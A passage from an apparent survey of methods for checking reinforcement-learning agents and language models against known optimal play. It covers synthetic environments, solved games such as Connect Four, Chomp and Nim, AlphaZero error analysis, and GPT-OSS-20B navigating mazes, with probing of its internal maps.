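| 1 | highest | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| 10 | highest | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| 50 | highest | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

The scores measure average closeness. The average share of noise is one half, and two unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the noisy recordings should score about $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$. They score close to that at every depth, so the hidden policy's actions seem to be about as evenly spread as intended.

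With 1 or 10 layers, cloning reproduces the noise, while IQL recovers about half of the performance lost to it. With 50 layers, both algorithms score about 0.80 even on perfect recordings, compared with 0.75 for always playing 0.5. Noise, exploration and delayed reward cannot explain this failure, because the perfect recordings contain the right action at every step. The algorithms failed to learn the mapping from states to actions. Pleiss and colleagues think 50,000 steps were probably too few. The networks may also have been too small or the training too short. Repeating the experiment with more data and no other changes would help determine whether too little data caused the failure.

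### Every state is worth the same

Pleiss and colleagues say that SMEs allow exact calculation of "instantaneous regret". What this amounts to follows from the definition of per-step loss. Suppose $h$ steps remain and poor actions do not end the episode. The hidden policy can earn 1 at every step from any state, so $V^*(s) = h$ throughout the cube. An action with reward $r(s,a)$ leaves $h - 1$ still to be earned, so $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + h - 1$. The per-step loss is therefore

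$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) = 1 - r(s,a).$$

By the regret identity, the agent's regret is the expected sum of these shortfalls. Delaying rewards does not change this as long as the evaluator credits each reward to the step that earned it. Early termination does change it, because an action that ends the episode also loses the remaining $h - 1$ in reward. Such an action at the start of a 100-step episode loses at least 99.

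With or without early termination, the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best one for the future, so an agent that maximized only its next reward could play perfectly. In Deep Sea the same agent would always go left and miss the treasure. SMEs therefore test little of the trade-off between immediate and later reward. In this respect they resemble contextual bandits, a simpler kind of task in which the action has no effect on the next state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, uses this property to distinguish contextual bandits from full sequential tasks. An action in an SME does affect the next state, but an agent can act optimally without taking that effect into account.

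An imperfect agent that has learned the hidden policy well in only one part of the cube can earn more by steering towards that part, much as the agent that plays $1 - s$ steers to 0. Its reward would then overstate how much it had learned. The package's evaluation function, described on PyPI's *SME-RL* page, avoids this problem by drawing states directly (10,000 by default) and comparing the agent's action with the optimal one in each. The result does not depend on where the agent goes, so it includes faults in states the agent does not visit.

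Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the states evenly spread rules out severe bottlenecks, abrupt changes in the dynamics and heavy-tailed randomness. Planning matters at bottlenecks because an early choice there determines what the agent can reach later. They describe SMEs as a way to study fundamental learning dynamics, not as simulations of environments with these features.

### Starting from the value function

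Tasks generated around a known optimum can include this trade-off. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) choose the optimal value function first and then solve for dynamics that make it correct. Their agents receive a penalty at each step for being away from a target and for the effort of acting, and try to keep the total low.

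In a simple version with one state number, one action number and no noise, each step costs $s^2 + a^2$, and each step of delay halves later costs. Suppose the designer wants the lowest possible total cost from state $s$ to be $2s^2$. If the next state is $f(s) + a$, one solution of the equations is $f(s) = \sqrt{2}\,s$, so the state drifts away from zero when the agent does nothing. The optimal action is $-s/\sqrt{2}$. From $s = 1$, this action costs 1.5 now and leads to a state where the lowest possible later cost is 0.5 after discounting, for a total of 2. Doing nothing on the first step and acting optimally afterward costs 1 now and 2 later after discounting, for a total of 3.

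Ibrahim and colleagues define regret as the optimal action's immediate reward minus the agent's, added up over the states the agent visits. Comparing immediate rewards works in an SME, but it is misleading here because an action can raise immediate reward while lowering future reward. For example, doing nothing at $s = 1$ has a regret of −0.5, which makes it look better than optimal, although its per-step loss is 1. They also measure the optimality gap, which compares total costs and doesn't have this flaw.

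The experiments tested agents on simulated robot arms, starting either from varied states or from the same state every time. The figures below are the average extra cost as a multiple of the optimal cost, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Varied starts | One repeated start |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 (49 to 845) | 65 (37 to 96) |
| SAC | 165 (46 to 347) | 1,510 (800 to 2,440) |
| TD3 | 59 (36 to 86) | 1,530 (761 to 2,690) |

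PPO ranks last of the three agents with varied starts and first with one repeated start. Its lead is clear, but the intervals for varied starts overlap, so the ranking there is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts give SAC and TD3 a richer store of experience to learn from. Even the best agent in each column incurred about 60 times the optimal cost.

In this approach, the action must enter the dynamics additively, the noise is Gaussian, and the benchmarks use quadratic costs. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that good results on their tasks do not guarantee robustness where these assumptions fail.

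### Outside the training range

The folding function keeps an SME agent inside the cube throughout training, but an evaluator can still test it on states outside. Pleiss and colleagues tested agents on 50,000 states from the cube and five shells around it, the outermost extending half a unit beyond each wall. Across all their experiments, performance was on average 1.38% lower in the nearest shell than in the cube, and 5.10% lower in the farthest. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.90 and 4.70.

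Agents that did better inside the cube also lost more in the farthest shell, with a correlation of 0.66. Part of this correlation arises because the loss is calculated from the inside score. If the inside and outside scores were equally variable and unrelated, the correlation would be 0.71.

The scores in the shells are hard to interpret because the hidden policy flattens there. Take a one-layer policy with one state number and a positive weight. Its optimal action is 0.5 at the centre of the cube, 0.96 at the upper wall and 0.9997 half a unit further out. If an agent's output rises too steeply and the software clips it to 1, the agent is almost exactly right in that region without having learned anything about it. An agent that always plays 0.5 gets steadily worse further out. Pleiss and colleagues mention this flattening and advise caution with agents whose actions are clipped, especially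 before training has converged.

A deeper problem is that nothing in training determines the right action outside the cube. Two agents could match the hidden policy perfectly inside the cube, earning identical rewards, and do opposite things outside it. Neither could have found out which behaviour the evaluator would count as correct. The "optimal" action outside the cube is whatever the generating network outputs. When Witty and colleagues altered the starting states in Amidar, the game's rules still determined what earned points, and the agent had experienced those rules in training. In an SME, a low score outside the cube may only mean that the agent extrapolates differently from the network that generated the task.

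Training from recordings would allow a fairer test. An evaluator could delete all recorded steps from one region inside the cube, train the agent on the rest and test it in the gap. The remaining recordings would still not determine the correct action in the gap, but they would surround it, and the hidden policy would not have flattened out there.

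## Solved games: checking strong players move by move

Computers can work out perfect play in some existing games, so evaluators don't always have to build a task around a known optimum. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. An exact solver calculates the result of any position, assuming both players make the best moves from there on. An evaluator can use a solver to check every move of a player too strong for a human to correct.

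The solver works backwards from finished games. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent can win, and otherwise it is a draw. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the value of position $s$ is

$$v(s) = \max_a \, [-v(s'_a)],$$

where $s'_a$ is the position after move $a$, valued from the opponent's side. The per-step loss of a move is the amount it takes off this value, so turning a win into a draw costs 1 and turning a win into a loss costs 2.

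Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, checked human chess players' moves against an endgame tablebase. Chess as a whole is unsolved, but tablebases list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. Using one that covered up to six pieces, the researchers checked 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. They decided against using a strong chess program as the reference because such a program may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result.

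### A tiny game of Chomp

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. Chomp is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available.

A solver can compute a Grundy number for every position in an impartial game. This is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. On a 2×2 Chomp board, we can compute these numbers by hand, leaving out the move that takes the poisoned square.

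| Squares left | Grundy numbers one move away | Grundy number | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned square only | none | 0 | loses |
| Poisoned square and the one to its right | 0 | 1 | wins |
| Poisoned square and the one below it | 0 | 1 | wins |
| All except the bottom-right square | 1, 1 | 0 | loses |
| All four | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | wins |

A position with Grundy number 0 is lost for the player to move, because every move leads to a position with a higher number, from which the opponent can always return to 0. On the full 2×2 board, the only move that reaches 0 is taking the bottom-right square.

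The first player can win on any larger square board in the same way. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answer each move in one with the same move in the other. Most other rectangles have no known simple strategy, so the solver has to calculate their Grundy numbers position by position.

### Strong play in Connect Four

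*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used solvers for both games to check agents modelled on AlphaZero. The original AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs to explore promising lines of play, and the agent favours the moves the search has explored most. The network then trains on the search's choices and the game results.

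Kong and colleagues trained a plain agent and one with solver supervision. For the supervised agent, they added a training term that raises the probability of the moves the solver rates best, but they did not use the solver in the search. They trained each agent three times from different random seeds, then recorded 60 self-play games for each setting. They measured the match rate (the share of moves that agree with the solver), the longest run of correct moves in a game, and the position of the first error, counting the opening move as 0.

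In Connect Four, the plain agent matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%) but played no perfect games. Its first error came at move 0.87 on average, within the first two moves. Solver supervision raised the match rate to 84.9% and delayed the first error to move 5.28 on average, but the supervised agent still played no perfect games. The longest correct run averaged 17 moves for both agents, about half a game.

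Requiring a perfect game is a severe test. A game lasted about 36 moves, so if errors fell at random, a player with a match rate of 78.5% would play a perfect game about once in 6,000 attempts, and a player with a match rate of 84.9% about once in 360. At these rates, it is unsurprising that none of the sixty games was perfect.

### When a winning move counts as an error

The match rate also depends on what counts as an error. The Connect Four solver gives faster wins higher scores. A player who wins with the last of their 21 discs scores 1, a player who wins one disc earlier scores 2, and losses are scored the same way but with a minus sign. Kong's group accept only moves with the highest score, so a move that keeps a win but delays it counts as an error, as does a move that brings defeat sooner in a lost position.

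They print one complete game by the plain agent, with 39 moves and eight errors. Three errors did not change the result, since one delayed a win and two hastened a loss. Counting only errors that changed the result raises the share of correct moves from 79% (31 of 39) to 87% (34 of 39). Anderson and colleagues also count only these errors, but they leave out lost positions because no move there can make the result worse. This excludes 13 of the 39 moves, and 21 of the remaining 26 (81%) are correct.

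In the printed game by the supervised agent, all three errors changed the result. Counting only such errors therefore narrows the gap between the two games from eight against three to five against three. These are single games, so we can't infer from them what the overall figure of 78.5% would be under another rule.

A wrong opening move is a serious error under any of these rules. With perfect play, the first player wins with their last disc, the slowest possible win, so a wrong opening move always gives the win away. In the plain agent's printed game, the first player opened in the second column from the right, which turned a won position into a lost one. The second player then made a mistake on the tenth move that put the first player back in a winning position. But after a correct opening move, the second player is already in a lost position, so a "wrong" reply can only make the loss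 come sooner.

For Chomp, Kong and colleagues accept any move to a position with Grundy number 0, however long the win then takes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, likewise count a move as a mistake only if it changes the result when they compare the chess program Leela Chess Zero with tablebases. This standard can be too lenient in chess, because a player could keep a won position without making progress until the game is drawn under the 50-move rule. In Connect Four and Chomp, every move uses up part of the board, so a player who never gives up a winning position eventually wins.

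### Perfect games and imperfect positions

For Chomp, Kong's group tested a third agent that also sees recent earlier positions. They also tested every agent on positions reached by random legal moves, many of which the agent might never reach in its own games. The table counts only moves from winning positions, since a lost position has no correct move.

| Board | Agent | Perfect games | Correct moves in games | Correct in sampled positions |
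|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 487 of 800 (61%) | 17 of 34 |
| 9×10 | With earlier positions | 0 of 60 | 272 of 563 (48%) | 6 of 34 |
| 9×10 | With solver supervision | 34 of 60 | 1,065 of 1,123 (95%) | 34 of 34 |
| 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 484 of 1,021 (47%) | 14 of 35 |
| 10×11 | With earlier positions | 0 of 60 | 317 of 685 (46%) | 10 of 35 |
| 10×11 | With solver supervision | 60 of 60 | 793 of 793 (100%) | 29 of 35 |

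On the 10×11 board, the supervised agent played perfectly on-path but got six of the 35 sampled positions wrong. Because the first player never made a mistake, the second player never had a winning position, and all 793 scored moves belong to the first player. Those games could not show whether the agent would punish an opponent's mistake when moving second. Kong and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on near-perfect games may be brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. The training method fits this explanation, since the solver labelled only positions from the agent's own games.

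The 26 flawed games in the 9×10 results are compatible with the agent making no errors in 34 sampled positions. It was wrong on about 5% of its scored moves during games, and a player with that error rate would get 34 positions in a row right about one time in six. A perfect game needed about 19 correct moves in a row, so even a low error rate produces many flawed games.

The samples are small. With 29 correct answers out of 35, the 95% confidence interval is 67% to 92%, and the positions are split among three separately trained networks, about a dozen each. The interval is still well below the perfect record in games, so the difference on the 10×11 board is unlikely to be due to chance. The data can't show how often the agent errs off-path, or in which kinds of position.

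Each agent also played only against itself. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) shows how much the choice of opponent can matter. Its hand-designed network for the chess endgame of king and rook against king mated one optimal defender 61.79% of the time, but could force mate against every possible defence only 8.66% of the time. An optimal defender holds out longest against perfect play, but another defence may give a flawed attacker more trouble.

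As a sanity check, Kong and colleagues tested the plain agent on square boards. In the two printed games, the winning side made no errors and the agent used the copying strategy. This confirms that the program handles the game correctly, but copying is much easier to learn than play on a 9×10 board.

### Errors in the policy, the value and the search

An AlphaZero agent can choose a bad move because of its policy, its value estimates or its search, and a solver can be used to test each separately. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) does this for tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. The only values used are win, draw and loss, so the speed of a win does not matter.

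With search, the agent quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that includes the same study, also reports results without search, where the agent chose moves directly from its policy. These results were considerably worse. The search had been correcting a policy that was far from optimal, which the results with search did not reveal.

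The value estimates were also faulty. In about 4% of positions, they indicated an almost certain loss when the agent had a forced win, or the reverse. Sometimes the policy chose the winning move while the value output predicted defeat. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen's group then trained another agent from random starting positions, and its value estimates had almost no large errors. The network could therefore learn the values, but the original agent had not trained enough on the relevant positions.

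Nobody could check every Connect Four position this way. Grupen and colleagues instead made a trained agent play the moves it considered worst, which took it to positions it would normally avoid. In 100,000 games, they found 52,768 different endgame positions with large value errors. Their Connect Four agents had trained on 7.5 million games, compared with 14,000 for each of Kong's. Kong's match rates therefore come from lightly trained agents and may be well below what AlphaZero's method can achieve.

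Kong's group propose misleading game results in the training data as a cause of the errors. When both sides make mistakes, a player in a lost position may still win, and the network then learns to rate that position as good. In the plain agent's Connect Four games, the player went on to win from 117 of the 814 lost positions (14%). The share was 17% for the supervised agent, even though it chose better moves. Misleading results may contribute to the errors, but these figures don't show that such results explain the difference between the agents.

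Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, on every three- and four-piece endgame position where a mistake was possible, apart from trivial endgames. Using only its policy, a strong version of the network made 20,884 mistakes in 4.7 million positions with king and pawn against king and pawn. A search of 400 simulated lines per move reduced this to 423. Search removed every mistake in the three-piece endgames.

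Search occasionally replaced a correct move with a worse one. In one position, the policy preferred a winning pawn move, but the value output gave a higher rating to a king move that only draws. The program chose the king move with searches of up to 1,600 simulations. From about 2,700 simulations onwards, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and the program played the pawn move. An engineer who saw only the final choice might have blamed the policy for the value output's error.

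### Nim and the difficulty of parity

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find a winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the units column has five ones and the eights column has one. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes every column even, so it is a winning move.

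Nim matters for other impartial games because, by the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap whose size is the position's Grundy number (*Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, 2025).

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the usual starting position against any opponent, from an "expert", which chooses correctly in every legal position. They accept any winning move as correct. The value output identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps and a little over 60% with six. With seven heaps, the value output was close to guessing and the policy was hardly better than random.

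The five-heap agent gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven. The value output correctly rated the position after the losing move as bad, but the policy had directed the search away from the winning move, so the search tried it only about nine times in more than four million simulations.

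Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Seeing half the board in chess gives some idea of who is winning, but hiding a few counters in Nim can remove all information about the result. A network is therefore not rewarded for partly understanding a Nim position. Engineers can set a network's weights by hand to compute parity exactly, so the difficulty is in learning the rule from examples.

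They ran two controls with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's, but the value table did no better than the network. In the second, they gave each player their own heaps, so that the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

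The first control suggests that the training method can work when the agent doesn't have to generalize between positions. The second control is weaker evidence for the parity explanation, because the new game is easier in other ways too. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that their type of network, which reads the heaps in order, may suit Nim poorly, since their order doesn't affect the best move.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) proposes showing the network recent positions as well as the current one. This proposal motivated the third agent in the Chomp experiments. That agent did no better than the plain agent on the larger board and did worse on the smaller one. Kong and colleagues don't regard this as evidence against the proposal for Nim. A Nim move changes only one heap, so the positions before and after it differ in a simple way, whereas a Chomp move can shorten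 many rows at once.

### Language models

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) checked the moves of language models in tic-tac-toe and Nim. They counted a move as correct if a perfect player could have chosen it, and left out positions where every legal move was optimal. Six smaller models made the correct choice 88.0% to 99.5% of the time in tic-tac-toe and 95.5% to 100% of the time in Nim. Three larger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly.

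The models might have memorized tic-tac-toe from their training data, so Rada and Lisý also disguised it. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe on a magic square. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the original game in about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the harder version, but chose correctly on 99.1% of moves. Two other models dropped to about 78%. Recall of familiar positions therefore can't fully explain how the models play, though they may recognize a game without naming it.

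In Connect Four, the three larger models each lost all ten games against an MCTS program with no neural network. Rada and Lisý thought exact labels would take too much computation, so they reported only the results and the number of moves. The models made 10.3 moves on average before losing, and Rada and Lisý concluded that they already fail in the opening. But a quick defeat doesn't show which move lost the game. Running the 30 games through a solver like the one Kong's group used would identify the first move that gave away a win or a draw.

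## A language model in a fully visible maze

A language model's moves are easier to check in a small maze than in Connect Four, because a computer can find the best moves from every square almost instantly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked every move of GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, in this way. They also examined the network's internal representations to find out whether a wrong move came from representing the maze incorrectly.

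At each step, the model receives the maze as a grid of symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It reasons in writing and then replies with up, down, left or right. The prompt asks it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Because the whole grid is visible every time, the model doesn't need to remember earlier steps or explore, so poor memory and poor exploration can't explain a wrong move. (With parts of the map hidden, the model did so badly that the researchers dropped that version.)

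The reference is A*, a search algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The estimate is the number of rows plus columns to the goal, ignoring walls. It is never too high, so the first complete route A* finds is a shortest one. Any move on a shortest route counts as correct.

### What a wrong move costs

Arghal and colleagues used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from open rooms to mazes without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run failed if the model had not reached the goal within 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

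Per-action accuracy is the share of moves that are optimal. Entropy measures how much the model's choices on the same square vary between runs. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far its mix of choices is from that of an optimal policy that chooses each of the best moves equally often. Neither entropy nor divergence measures how often the model makes mistakes. A model that always makes the same wrong move has an entropy of 0. If up and left are equally good and the model always goes up, the divergence is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though every move is optimal.

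Accuracy is closely related to per-step loss in this task. A move to a neighbouring open square always changes the distance to the goal by exactly one step, so a wrong move wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. Walking into a wall wastes one. A model pacing back and forth scores 50%, because every second move is correct. If the shortest route is 20 moves, the limit is 30, so a model that never hits a wall can make at most five wrong moves and still reach the goal. Its accuracy on a successful run is therefore at least 83%.

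Average accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Entropy and divergence rose. Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal up to about 20 steps, beyond which the data were noisy. But long distances occur mainly in large or dense grids. When Arghal and colleagues separated the three factors, size and density had the most consistent effects, and distance had much effect only on the larger grids.

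These results are for the model's "low" reasoning setting. The researchers chose it because the model otherwise failed to finish reasoning on large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (word pieces). The decline may therefore partly reflect how little the model reasoned.

### Rotating and reflecting the maze

A model might do well only in mazes with a particular layout, for example because it is better at moving right than left. To look for such biases, Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (swapping rows and columns), or exchanged the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length. None of the changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of original and altered grids. The p-values for accuracy ranged from 0.179 to 0.838.

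A non-significant result means that the data did not provide enough evidence of a difference, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains. A real effect can produce such a result if the data are too few or too variable. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to support the claim that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say three percentage points of accuracy. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a drop larger than that and a rise larger than that. The researcher can call the two conditions equivalent only if both tests succeed. Arghal and colleagues report small effect sizes, at most 0.109, which makes a large average difference unlikely, but they did not set a threshold for how large a difference would matter.

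The averages may also not reveal the bias. If the model is bad at moving left and the program that generates the grids favours no direction, reflection makes some grids harder for the model and others easier, and the two effects cancel out. Comparing grids where the goal is to the left with grids where it is to the right would detect this bias.

A maze's text format can matter much more than its orientation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave language models the same mazes either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters. Gemini-2.5-Flash, when told to reason step by step, solved 86% of 5×5 mazes given as lists and 34% of those given as grids. GPT-OSS-20B may not share this weakness, but the rotation tests can't rule it out because they never change the format.

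### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues then added objects to the maze. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal, so it can handle a necessary detour.

Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An agent that competently pursued the key as its goal would have collected it far more often. The model's success rate was 98.9% and its accuracy 97.2%, so an evaluator who saw only these averages would have had little reason to suspect that the key affected its moves.

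The 75% should be compared with a baseline. Each move between open squares goes either towards the key or away from it, so a model that ignored the key might still move towards it about half the time, or more if the layout favours that direction. Running the same grids without the key and counting moves towards the key's former square would give the right baseline.

Arghal and colleagues used a matched control in their third test. The maze has two equally short routes, one of which contains a useless key, and the control is the same maze without the key. They ran about 100 pairs with a limit of 30 moves.

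| | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

The success rate is lower with the key, but accuracy is higher. This can happen because success depends only on reaching the goal within the move limit, while accuracy counts good moves even in failed runs. Suppose the shortest route is 20 moves and the limit is 30. If one run follows the route perfectly and another paces back and forth until the limit, the success rate is 50% and the average accuracy is 75%. If both runs instead make 24 correct moves and six wrong ones, each ends two steps short of the goal, so the success rate falls to zero even though average accuracy rises to 80%.

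Arghal and colleagues conclude that the attraction to the key slightly improved accuracy but lowered success. Both differences could easily be due to chance. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in success is from a drop of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 8. The change in accuracy is 1.7 points, while individual runs typically varied by about 16 points.

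Neither measure can detect a preference for the key itself. Both routes are optimal, so choosing the one with the key has a per-step loss of zero. The pickup rate is better evidence, since a model that chose evenly between the routes would be unlikely to take the one with the key in 67% of about 100 runs. But the model might have favoured that side of the maze anyway. The control runs could test this by showing how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it. The paper instead reports how much the paths overlapped in each pair of runs. On average, the squares visited in both runs made up 66% of those visited in either. Because the model's replies are partly random, two runs without a key would also differ, so the natural baseline would be the overlap between such runs.

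The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. But in the prompt for these tests, they also explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key must come before the door, even when the maze had no door. Repeating the test without that explanation, or with a meaningless symbol in place of the key, would help separate these two possible causes.

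### Reading the map from the network

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief, such as placing the goal one column too far left, or from a poor choice despite a correct belief. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the model's picture of the maze from its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning. Given these activations and the coordinates of a square, the probe predicts whether the square is a wall, is open, or contains the agent or the goal. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of the maze.

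The probe labelled roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly, but its maps were imprecise. Arghal and colleagues show on their conference poster that, on 7×7 grids, the probe's best guess of position was exactly right 83% of the time for the agent and 80% for the goal. On 15×15 grids, these figures fell to 40% and 20%, though the guesses were on average less than two steps from the true positions.

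The researchers then ran A* on each decoded map and checked whether the model's moves were optimal on that map. The last column below gives the share of wrong moves that would have been right if the decoded map had been the real maze.

| Grids | Optimal in the true maze | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
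| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Wall density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Wall density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Wall density 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that inaccurate internal maps explain a substantial share of the errors.

The paper's other figures weaken this inference. If the decoded maps accurately captured the model's internal map of the maze, and the model chose its moves sensibly from that map, the moves should fit the decoded maps better than the true maze. On 15×15 grids, they fit both about equally well. Out of 100 moves, about 21 were wrong in the true maze, and 13 of those fit the decoded map. About 21 did not fit the decoded map, and 13 of those were correct in the true maze. On 7×7 grids, when a move was correct in only one of the two, it was the true maze nearly nine times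 out of ten.

An imprecise decoded map can also make an error look reasonable by accident. Suppose the goal is directly above the agent in an open room, and the model moves left. If the probe places the goal one column too far left, moving left is optimal on the decoded map, whatever caused the move. One could estimate how often this happens by chance by shifting the true positions in random directions by the same distances as the probe's errors, then recalculating the table's last column.

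Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to reducing each blurry map to a single best guess. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true maze did. Their explanation is plausible, but allowing more positions can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal. A fair comparison would give the true maze the same number of randomly chosen nearby positions.

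### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Information can be present in a network without affecting its behavior. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations that represent the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count.

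Arghal and colleagues tried similar replacements on 7×7 grids. They ran the model with the agent or the goal placed elsewhere, so that a different move was correct, then inserted activations from that run into the original run. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but this overwrites nearly everything the model has computed at those positions, so it is weak evidence that the model relies on a map. The researchers leave open whether the decoded maps causally affect the model's moves.

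Stronger evidence exists for other models. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on mazes and found internal features that represented openings between squares. Switching on the feature for a nonexistent opening could make the model route its path through that opening. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) located a signal for the next sub-task in a model that writes code. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the same sub-task up to 96% of the time. They also found evidence that the model repeatedly reads its task from the prompt. If GPT-OSS-20B re-reads the grid in the same way, it may recover the original positions after a change to one layer, which would help explain the 456 failed attempts.

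Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations from before the model's reasoning, the best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 0.1%. After the reasoning, the decoder's accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, but longer sequences became harder to predict. The decoded maps also became less accurate, dropping from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the overall layout towards the immediate move.

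Random guessing is a weak baseline for decoding a plan, because routes often continue in the same direction. A decoder that can read the rough positions of the agent and the goal could also work out a likely route itself. Arghal and colleagues tried to limit this by predicting all ten moves at once and by comparing decoders of different sizes. The largest decoder did not do consistently better, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself. But with 3,000 training runs, it may have had too little data.

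Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used a probe to look for signs of routes that a language model had not chosen, and compared it with a stricter baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. The probe was right on both mazes of a matched pair in 2% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the baseline.

An evaluator could test the wrong-belief explanation more simply, without a probe, by adding the exact coordinates of the agent and the goal to the prompt. If wrong beliefs about these positions cause many of the errors, accuracy should rise, especially on large grids. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely in how the model handles walls or plans its route.

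### Pursuing a goal relative to ability

A model with a correct map may still choose badly, either because it can't plan a better route or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the second possibility. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0}]},$$

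where $R_{\pi}$ is the agent's total reward, $R_0$ is what random actions earn, and $R_c$ is the most that an agent with the same abilities could earn. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if its result is far from optimal.

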